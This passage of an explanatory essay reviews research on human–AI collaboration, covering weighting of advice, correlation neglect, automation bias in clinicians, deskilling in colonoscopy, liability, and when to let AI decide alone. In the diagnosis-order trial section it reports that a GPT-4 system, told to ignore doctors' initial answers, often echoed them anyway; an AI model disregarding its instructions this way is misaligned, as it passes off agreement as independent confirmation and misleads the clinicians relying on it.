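The manager's fixed weight of 0.2 produced the same pattern as the last two rows, with synergy when he was the better forecaster and a large loss when the model was better. People who adjust their weights too little to the quality of the advice will tend to get these results, so the rows don't necessarily mean that people use good advice badly and bad advice well. The meta-analysis can't confirm this explanation, because the experiments in the two rows also differed in their tasks and participants.

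Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses when the task was to make a decision and significantly greater gains when it was to create content. A person writing with an AI can keep the good parts of a draft and rewrite the rest, but a moderator who disagrees with a detector has to choose one answer.

The experiments are also getting old. The researchers searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, and GPT-4 came out only in March 2023. The results are therefore better evidence of how people treat a classifier's label or score than of how they treat a chatbot that can argue for its answer. Models have improved a lot since then. If people's habits haven't changed, more tasks now belong in the last row of the table.

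Newer reviews, mostly of medicine, reach similar conclusions. Peng Liu and co-workers analysed 52 clinical studies in 2025. Their abstract, reproduced in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, says that medical AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the combination rarely achieves full complementarity. The Hindustan Times article probably describes the same analysis, though it doesn't name it. It reports that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, and that fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI. For a hospital deciding whether to try such teams, "fewer than half" is much more encouraging than "rarely".

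*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, most of which reported benefits for human-AI teams. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. A review that counts any benefit over unaided clinicians will also sound more positive than one that counts only synergy.

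### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misjudge advice because they overlook how much of it they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. Taken alone, a flag from either means a 6.5% chance of disease. If their errors are independent, a flag from both raises it to 83.1%.

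Now suppose the doctor and the AI look at the same X-rays, and the AI flags exactly the patients the doctor flags. The AI's flag adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the flag as separate evidence will believe the chance is 83%. This mistake is called correlation neglect. Kerrigan's method of multiplying probabilities leads to the same mistake when the human and the model have read the same text.

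Amin and colleagues work out what this does to accuracy. In their model, the person and the AI each base a numerical estimate on clues from a common pool. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate each of them is, but treats the two estimates as independent. The expected squared error with AI advice is then

squared error = 1/T + (2 × overlap × A) / T²

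where T = P + H + A. The letters stand for the precision (one divided by the variance) of what was known beforehand, of the human's clues and of the AI's clues. If the overlap is zero, only 1/T remains and correlation neglect does no harm.

Suppose the manager has 12 clues about next week's appeals, which cut the squared error from 100 to 50, and he already knows two thirds of the model's clues. The formula gives the following results:

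| Model's clues | Already known to the manager | Model alone | Manager who double-counts | Manager who uses the model perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 66.7 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| 12 | 8 | 50.0 | 48.1 | 45.5 |
| 15 | 10 | 44.4 | 46.5 | 43.2 |

With advice from the weakest model, he does slightly worse than his 50 without advice, even though the model has two clues he lacks. With the middle model, he and the model together do better than either would alone. The platform would do better to use the strongest model alone, unless the manager could learn to use it perfectly.

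More generally, Amin and colleagues prove that a sufficiently weak AI makes such a person's decisions worse whenever the person already knows more than half of the AI's information. Above a certain overlap, which is 75% in this example, synergy is impossible however capable the AI is.

The harm is modest, though. The formula implies that double-counting can raise a person's squared error by at most 12.5% above what it was without the AI. People usually lose more by missing the improvement that the AI could have given them.

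Distrust of algorithms may help here. In the first row, the manager gives the model's estimate a weight of 0.20 in his final answer, but the best weight would be about 0.10. A colleague mildly averse to algorithms could give it less weight and end up closer to the right answer, though for the wrong reason. Telling people to trust AI more could therefore make their answers less accurate when they and the AI rely on the same evidence.

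All of this is theory. Amin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people neglected correlations, but they didn't run one themselves. Real people also probably don't know the accuracies that people in the model know. Still, Amin and colleagues make sensible practical suggestions, which are to train AI to predict what people miss and to design interfaces that separate new information from what the person already has. A moderator can do more with "this word is a slur in Brazil" than with "90% hateful", because she can tell whether she already knew the word was a slur there.

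The model also assumes that people never learn. If their habits stay fixed, there is always some level of AI ability beyond which the AI does better alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that learning to use AI well could raise that level.

### Does feedback help?

Most experiments have given people little chance to learn. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) examined how the 74 studies behind the Vaccaro meta-analysis were run. The typical study had a single session with no practice, and the median number of cases was 30. Only ten of the 74 gave outcome feedback by showing participants the correct answer after each case.

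Without feedback, people can't find out how good the AI is, let alone which cases it gets wrong. Someone who works with a detector for a year may learn that it can't handle sarcasm, but a participant who sees 30 posts and no correct answers can't discover this.

The researchers then compared the studies with and without feedback, again using g against the better of the human and the AI:

| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback |
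|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

The evidence in the first row is weak. Both 95% intervals include or reach zero, and Berger and colleagues call the difference tentative. The evidence is stronger for studies in which the AI explained its answers. Those without feedback showed a clear loss (interval −0.48 to −0.11). The estimate for those with feedback was positive, but it rested on only 24 results and its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

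Berger and colleagues argue that explanations help only if people can check how reliable the AI is. This is plausible because a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and feedback lets people discover that some convincing explanations lead to wrong answers. The pattern also helps explain why the original meta-analysis found no overall benefit from explanations, since most of the studies that offered them gave no feedback.

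Still, none of the 74 studies randomly assigned who received feedback, so the studies with feedback may have used easier tasks or more motivated participants. The researchers checked the other factors in the original meta-analysis and found the same pattern, but that check can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. A version of the paper under another title, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, says that experiments that vary the opportunity to learn are still needed.

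Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies that had data for every case. Participants learned to follow a more accurate AI over time only when they had informative signals to learn from.

A platform could act on this before better evidence arrives, because feedback is easy to try where correct answers exist. The manager, for example, learns within a week how many appeals came in. Feedback is harder to get right in moderation, because if annotators misread a dialect that the moderator understands, feedback based on their votes would teach her to follow a detector that makes the same mistake.

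### Should the AI or the person answer first?

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 US doctors who saw an AI's diagnoses either before or after giving their own. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate. One group saw the AI's diagnoses first. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. The system could also summarize where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis.

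| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, apparently because it reports the median.)

Both orders improved on ordinary resources, but neither achieved synergy. After adjusting for differences between cases and doctors, the difference between the orders was 3.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). This was not statistically significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). A larger trial would need to confirm this result before it justified redesigning a clinic.

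The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI, so their rise to 82% includes any gain they would have made just by looking at the case again. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps went up in 36% of cases and down in 8%.

The design of the tool may matter more than the order. An earlier trial by Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and co-workers used the same cases with ordinary GPT-4. According to epocrates, the median score was 74% for doctors without the AI, 76% for doctors who used it, and 92% for the AI alone. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to their collaborative version. They may be right, but their doctors also had more experience with such tools. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

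If the doctor goes first, the AI may copy the doctor's answer. The researchers in the trial checked 29 cases from each group. All three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 14 cases when the doctor had answered first, but in only one when the AI had gone first. The model had been instructed to ignore the doctor's answer, but it evidently didn't always do so.

If an AI system sees a doctor's answer before analysing the case, its second opinion can simply repeat that answer, and a doctor who neglects the correlation will mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. An easy remedy is for the system to analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer and show its result afterwards.

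The analysis of 52 clinical studies also supports earlier access to AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises it as finding that clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence. The advice to collect human answers before showing the AI's was for systems that merge two opinions by formula and need them to be independent, so this finding doesn't contradict it. When the doctor makes the decision and the AI is more accurate, more influence from the AI will often improve the average result, but it will also pass on more of the AI's mistakes.

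### An experiment in which people beat the AI

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found synergy in a classroom game with 69 participants. The players managed the stock of a fashion product, choosing how many units to order in each period. They earned money on sales and paid to store unsold units. Deliveries could arrive late or never.

Players could get advice from a standard inventory formula and from a language model that had seen the formula's recommendation. The score is profit divided by the revenue from meeting all demand and never having leftover stock, so a perfect score of 1 is practically impossible.

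| Who places the orders | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, with the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| Person, with the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Person, with the formula's and the model's advice | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

To test for synergy, the researchers took the higher of the "human alone" and language model scores in each of the game's three scenarios and averaged them, which gave 0.484. People with the model's advice scored 0.534, about 10% more (p = 0.0001). The "human alone" group still had the formula's advice, so the experiment measures what a language model adds for people who already have a simpler tool. This baseline is realistic for a business, but the game had no group of unaided people.

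The conditions were favourable in ways that fit the other evidence. On average, the person and the model were almost equally good, so even a badly chosen weight would have done little harm. Players read the model's reasoning and saw the actual demand after every order, so they had both explanations and feedback. The experiment didn't vary these conditions separately, so it can't show which of them mattered.

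The players also had clear reasons for their corrections. They often departed from the model's recommendation just after a jump in demand. In the scenario with lost deliveries, the model sometimes kept counting orders that would never arrive, and players ordered more than it recommended. A stronger model might detect the lost deliveries itself, leaving players less to correct.

Having people guide the model worked much less well than having the model advise people, although both arrangements combined a person's judgement with the model's. Players could give guidance only every four periods, so a player who spotted a lost delivery might have to wait to report it.

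An average gain doesn't mean that each person gained. If weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it, the group's average score would beat both the model's and that of people playing alone, even though nobody improved on the better of their own judgement and the model's. Nobody played the same scenario both with and without the model, so Baek and colleagues couldn't check this directly. Instead, they compared the distributions of scores. If 80% of people would score 0.5 or less by using the better of the two judgements, but only 40% score that low when they collaborate, at least 40% must have gained.

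By this method, at least 30% to 60% of players gained, depending on the scenario. I would treat these figures with caution because each group had only about 21 players per scenario, few enough that chance alone can easily produce a gap of well over 10 points. The average individual gain was clearly above zero in only one of the three scenarios, and was slightly negative in the scenario where the model did especially well.

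## What goes wrong when people defer to the AI?

The argument for deferring to an AI is that it is right more often than you are, and when you disagree with it, you can't tell which of you is wrong. So if you want to be right as often as possible, you should always adopt its answer. This conclusion follows from the log-odds rule for the moderator who is right on 80% of posts and sees only the yes-or-no answer of a detector that is right on 90%. Copying the detector raises her accuracy from 80% to 90%.

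The argument for deferring to the AI relies on premises that may be false. The AI was more accurate on average across the cases in some test, but it may not be more accurate on the case at hand, and people can sometimes tell when it is wrong. The argument also assumes that nothing else changes once people start copying the AI, and that accuracy is all they care about.

### The broken leg

In a classic counterexample from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, and it is usually right. But an observer knows that the man has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula, however good its record, because that record comes from evenings when the man could walk.

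Such a fact has to be strong evidence to justify overruling the detector. Before the moderator reads a post, the odds that the detector is right about it are 9 to 1. If she only has an impression that the post is harmless, the odds fall to 9 to 4, and she should still follow the detector. But if she recognises the supposed slur as the surname of a footballer who scored last night, and a fact like this turns up 50 times as often with harmless posts as with hateful ones, the odds become 9 to 50, which gives the detector only a 15% chance of being right. This calculation works only if the detector's verdict didn't already take the footballer into account.

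People also see exceptions that aren't there. Campagner and colleagues turn Meehl's broken-leg case into a formal condition, which requires only that the human sometimes catches a disease the AI missed and sometimes clears a false alarm. That condition is easy to meet, but the seven clinical studies showed that real exceptions don't always outnumber imagined ones. A moderator who wants to overrule the detector should therefore ask what information she has that the detector lacks, because feeling sure isn't enough.

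### Can people tell when the AI is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard evidence against them. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. The review calls an experiment by Dratsch and co-workers the clearest measurement of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

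| Radiologists | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column combines the other two in proportion to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. The pretend AI was right on 70% of those 40 mammograms, so all but the most experienced radiologists would have done better to copy it every time. They repeated or failed to correct most of its mistakes, and got about a fifth of the cases wrong when its suggestion was right. The figures don't show how the radiologists would have done on their own.

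Training doesn't fully protect doctors from AI errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The half who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those who received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%.

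The gap between those scores is 11.6 points. The trial also reports an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7), and the Italian news agency LaPresse mixes the two when it describes a 14-point drop from 84.9% to 73.3%. "Drop" is also the wrong word, because the scores come from two separate groups of doctors. Both groups worked with AI, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice and can't show that bad advice is worse than none.

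The harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Assuming both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the misled doctors scored about 62% on the other three, 23 points lower than the doctors with good advice. Errors this harmful on one case in ten would lower their overall score by about 2.3 points.

It is unclear whether experience helps doctors resist wrong AI advice. Massimo Ciccozzi and Francesco Branda, who discuss the trial in a letter to the journal *NEJM AI*, told LaPresse that doctors with over ten years' experience were the most vulnerable. The mammogram experiment found the opposite. Only 22 doctors in the trial got wrong advice, so splitting them by experience leaves very few in each group, and Ciccozzi and Branda's claim needs better evidence.

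Planted errors may also be harder or easier to resist than an AI's ordinary ones. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer readings of heart traces that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. Even so, they rejected far more of the errors than the radiologists did.

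People do better when they have some sign of which answers to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested this with 72 doctors trained in AI, who saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light and accuracy rating for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

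The result is hard to generalise because the ratings came from three other language models. The researchers had planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for models other than ChatGPT to share them. When a model makes a mistake of its own, other models often make it too, so the light may well be green even though the answer is wrong.

### Do people learn from the AI's failures?

A doctor who can't tell when the AI is wrong about an individual patient might still notice after many cases that it is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), with two online experiments on 223 people who said they were doctors. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the participant chose whether to give the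 drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. Participants rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

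| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

People kept following the false labels through 60 outcomes that contradicted them. One reason may be that acting on a label creates evidence for it. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "high" patients would recover and only 48% of the "low" ones, because more of the "high" patients got the drug. To notice the error, a doctor would have to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. Because so many "low" patients went untreated, that group lost between six and seven recoveries in every 30 patients, compared with fewer than two in the other group.

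This excuse doesn't apply to the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often with or without treatment. On average, participants left about 19 of the 30 "low" patients untreated and could see that most of them recovered anyway, yet they still rated the drug at 47. Their ratings for the "high" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which is the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many participants may have reported that number without asking how many patients would have recovered without treatment.

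Asking doctors how much they trust an AI may not reveal how much weight they give it. In the first experiment, participants who rated the AI as less reliable let its labels influence their treatment decisions about as much as the others did.

Vinas and colleagues accept that some of this behaviour could be sensible. The participants knew nothing about the disease, and they probably assumed that someone had validated the AI, as a hospital normally would. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons help explain why participants followed the labels at first, but they are a weaker explanation for the ratings participants gave after 60 patients. No group saw the same labels from a human source, so the experiments can't show that AI labels are more persuasive than human ones. Ordinary internet users made the same mistakes in the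 team's earlier experiments.

### When agreement stops being evidence

Copying also changes how much others can learn from a person's answers, because the log-odds rule assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the moderator can see the detector's answer and adopts it on a random half of the posts. On the rest, she judges for herself and is right 80% of the time, as before.

| Posts she copies | Her accuracy | Share they agree on | Accuracy when they agree | What the formula gives | AI errors she gets right, per 100 posts |
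|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 74% | 97% | 97% | 8 |
| Half | 85% | 87% | 93% | 98% | 4 |
| All | 90% | 100% | 90% | 99% | 0 |

If she copies all the detector's answers, her record improves, but her agreement adds no information because she would have agreed whatever the post said. A platform that updates her weight from her results would still raise it from 1.39 to 2.20, the same as the detector's. It would then treat each shared answer as 99% certain when it is right 90% of the time.

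Keeping her old weight doesn't solve the problem, because the platform learned it from independent answers that she no longer gives. If a second moderator joins the panel and one of the two always copies the detector, those two matching votes form a majority, so the panel always gives the detector's answer. The panel's accuracy then falls from 92.8% to 90%.

Copying also removes a warning signal. Suppose new slang cuts the detector's accuracy from 90% to 70%. An independent moderator who understands the slang would now disagree with it on 38 posts in 100, up from 26, and somebody would probably investigate. If she copies every answer, they never disagree. The platform can guard against this by hiding the detector's answer on a random sample of posts and estimating both judges' accuracy from that sample alone.

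### Do people lose the skill to judge alone?

The best evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some dates but not others. In roughly the three months before the software was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), about a fifth of its original level.

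Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to the software become less focused without it. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, so the rate should, if anything, have risen. The decline remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

But the doctors' working conditions changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest declines, perhaps partly because those initial rates were high by chance. Even the examinations with AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is below the old unaided rate, although such software has raised detection by about 8 points in trials. This is easier to explain if the patients or the workload had changed as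 well. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination stayed the same.

If the decline is real, it affects how to read other studies. In the later period, doctors did 2.9 points better with AI than without it, but only because their results without AI had fallen.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

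| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the removal differed significantly from its rate before. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but adjusting for patients and doctors almost eliminates it. Three of the doctors who had found fewer polyps than average did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase, which raised the group's rate.

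The study can't rule out a decline, though. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A 24% fall in the odds would have lowered their detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. They also mention a three-year study by Okumura and co-workers in which detection without AI didn't decline, although the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss. A lasting loss of skill remains unproven, but a temporary lapse is plausible while people alternate between working with and without AI. Such a lapse would matter a great deal for deferral, because people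 would then be judging alone the cases that are hard for the AI.

### Blame and the law

A doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong leaves a record of having ignored a correct warning. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), published by Axios in November, reports on simulated malpractice trials that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues described in *NEJM AI*. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient. In another, involving a missed lung cancer, 78.7% did. Both rates were higher than when the AI had also found nothing wrong. Bettelheim doesn't give those lower rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

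Jurors were less likely to rule against the doctor after they learned the AI's error rate. This seems right, since ignoring a flag is much easier to defend if most of the AI's flags are false.

A doctor may end up in court for ignoring an AI's correct flag, but is unlikely to for ordering a scan because of a false one. The legally safest policy is therefore to act whenever either the doctor or the AI flags a problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The doctor is right on 80% of patients and the AI on 90%, whether or not the patients are ill, and their errors are independent. The doctor alone would catch 80 of the sick patients and raise 180 false alarms. Acting on either opinion would catch 98 and raise 252 false alarms. Catching more cases may be worth the extra false alarms for a brain bleed, but fear of a lawsuit pushes doctors to act on either opinion even where it isn't.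 Bernstein warns of such "defensive medicine", which costs money and worries patients.

The American Medical Association wants laws that protect doctors from liability when AI products harm patients and that require developers to disclose performance data. Publishing error rates would help even without the liability protection, since both jurors and doctors seem to use them.

The EU's AI Act calls for people to oversee high-risk systems, including those in healthcare, and to validate or reject their output, as Vinas and colleagues note. Article 14, which mentions automation bias by name, requires providers to design these systems so that the people in charge can remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and can disregard or override their recommendations. This duty doesn't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an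 amendment in force since July moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Knowing that AI can be wrong may not help much on its own. The doctors in Pakistan had studied the limits of language models for 20 hours and still scored lower when the advice was wrong, although the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course helped. The traffic light experiment suggests that people overseeing an AI need information about the particular case. The power to override the AI also does little good if a doctor expects to be penalized for using it.

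### The cost of ignoring good advice

These risks have to be weighed against the harm people do by rejecting an AI that is right. In the trial reported by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, GPT-4 alone did much better than doctors who could use it. The 50 doctors in the trial were 26 fully qualified specialists and 24 still in training. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors without access to it, but access raised doctors' scores by only two points, and even that could be chance. The remaining 14-point gap is as large as the adjusted loss in Pakistan, where half of the advice was wrong.

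Under-reliance explains only part of that shortfall. The doctors wrote their own questions for the model, so some may never have seen the answer it gave the researchers.

The seven clinical studies are clearer on this point because every clinician saw the AI's answer. In six of them, clinicians made more errors by rejecting correct AI answers (under-reliance) than by following wrong ones (over-reliance). The exception was the study of colorectal lesions, with 540 errors from over-reliance and 251 from under-reliance. Across all seven studies, Campagner and colleagues counted 1,944 errors from under-reliance and 855 from over-reliance.

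Automation bias may be more common in general than these totals suggest, because in all seven studies clinicians committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, which probably made them more reluctant to change it. The doctors in the Vinas experiments saw the AI's label first and mostly went along with it. To find out which problem it has, a hospital needs to count both kinds of lost answer, which it can do only for cases where it recorded the doctor's opinion before showing the AI's.

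## How should the human share change as the AI improves?

A better AI usually leaves people with less to decide. In the earlier appeals-forecasting example, with an error correlation of 0.25, halving the model's error spread cuts the weaker manager's best weight from 12.5% to zero. But this calculation uses the same weight for every case, and even a very good AI is unsure about some cases. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out which cases people should still decide and tested the answer in a fact-checking experiment. The paper's August 2026 version also projects what a stronger model would change.

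### Which cases should the AI decide alone?

The method depends on one curve, V(x), which gives the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x, the AI's calibrated probability that the statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when x is above 50% and "false" otherwise, so its chance of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x. The person should decide where V(x) is higher than the AI's chance of being right, and the AI should decide alone where V(x) is lower.

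These are four points on the curve from the experiment:

| AI's probability of "true" | Person who sees it, V(x) | AI alone | Better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% | AI |
| 50% | 62% | 50% | Person |
| 57% | 64% | 57% | Person |
| 81% | 79% | 81% | AI |

A person who used the AI's probability perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy it. So in this framework, automating a case improves accuracy only because people misuse the advice.

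The shape of the curve also shows how precisely to tell people the AI's confidence. Suppose the AI gives one statement 40% and another 60%. The system could show these exact numbers or show 50% for both. Showing the exact numbers is at least as good if the average of V(40%) and V(60%) is no lower than V(50%). This condition always holds if the curve is convex (bends upwards like a bowl). The condition can fail if people put in much less effort when the AI seems sure.

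Agarwal and colleagues assume that accuracy depends only on the probability people see, not on the wording or on which other cases the AI keeps. If so, a designer can estimate once how accuracy varies with that probability, then use the result to predict the accuracy of untried arrangements.

### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 crowd workers in the US each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. About 65% of the statements were true. For each statement, the workers saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents per correct answer, plus a chance to win $20, and saw the correct answer after each judgement.

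The workers were right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3%. But people did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse when it was more confident. The curve was approximately convex, so Agarwal and colleagues predicted that the best policy would let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and show people its exact probability on the rest.

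In September 2024 they tested five policies on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under every policy. The last column averages human time over all statements, including those the AI decided.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI signals | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
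| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual results. (The 73.5% is the result of the first stage, which used the same policy.) The largest error was for people without AI, probably because the statements GPT-4o was confident about were also slightly easier for people.

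The best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than GPT-4o alone and 6 points more accurate than people alone, so it achieved synergy. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing the statements well between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). A probability near 50% contains little information, so people lose little by not seeing it. AI advice was much more useful when people had to judge every statement, raising accuracy by about 3.5 points.

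The researchers also estimated that a formula combining the AI's probability with the participants' own ratings would have reached 75.3% accuracy, barely more than the best policy.

People probably did well on the uncertain statements partly because they could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't. A platform should expect less from moderators who have only the same information as its detector.

### Why people gave the AI too little weight

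Participants responded too little to the AI mainly because they overrated their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. To separate this overconfidence from distrust of the AI, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how participants combined the two sources. In one version of the model, a person multiplies the log-odds from each source by a weight and adds the results. If the two sources are independent and calibrated, and true and false statements are equally common, both weights should be 1. Participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and themselves a weight of 1.6.

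Suppose a participant's own search suggests a 70% chance that a statement is true, and the AI gives it 20%. Combining the two correctly gives 37%, so the best answer is "false". A participant who gives their own search a weight of 1.6 and the AI a weight of 0.8 arrives at 56% and answers "true".

In the main analysis, correcting the crowd workers' overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting their neglect of the AI by only 0.1. An earlier study, also led by Agarwal, found that radiologists mainly neglected the AI, giving its information a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.87. In the same example, the radiologists would reach 59%, so they would make the same mistake as the crowd workers for a different reason. The crowd workers would probably benefit more from feedback on their own record, while the radiologists need evidence about the AI.

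Agarwal and colleagues calculate that exaggerating the AI's confidence to compensate would raise accuracy only until people learned what the numbers really meant. If the AI showed 100% whenever the real figure was at least 75%, and people decided every case, accuracy would be 74.7% while they took the numbers at face value. It would fall to 73.3% once they learned the real meaning, compared with 73.5% for honest numbers.

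### What would a stronger model change?

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of an upgrade by keeping the human curve from 2024 and replacing GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. They used 5,000 of the statements. The results are projections, since nobody worked with the newer model.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
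| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements people decide under the best policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still decide about one statement in seven, but the gain over full automation would shrink from 2.3 points to about 0.4. On most of the statements left to people, the person and the AI would be almost equally accurate. People must check about 20 statements for each additional correct answer with GPT-4o, and roughly 35 with Sol. At 45 seconds per statement, checking 35 takes about 26 minutes.

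The upgrade would also leave any organisation that insists on human decisions in every case less accurate than the model alone. People who saw GPT-4o's probabilities were slightly more accurate than GPT-4o alone, but with Sol they would be 3.4 points less accurate than the model. This is in line with the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was the stronger judge.

The human share depends on how often the AI is unsure, not on how often it is right. Without web search, Sol is right about 80% of the time, and people should decide 14.2% of statements. Web search raises Sol's accuracy by six points but lowers the human share only to 13.9%.

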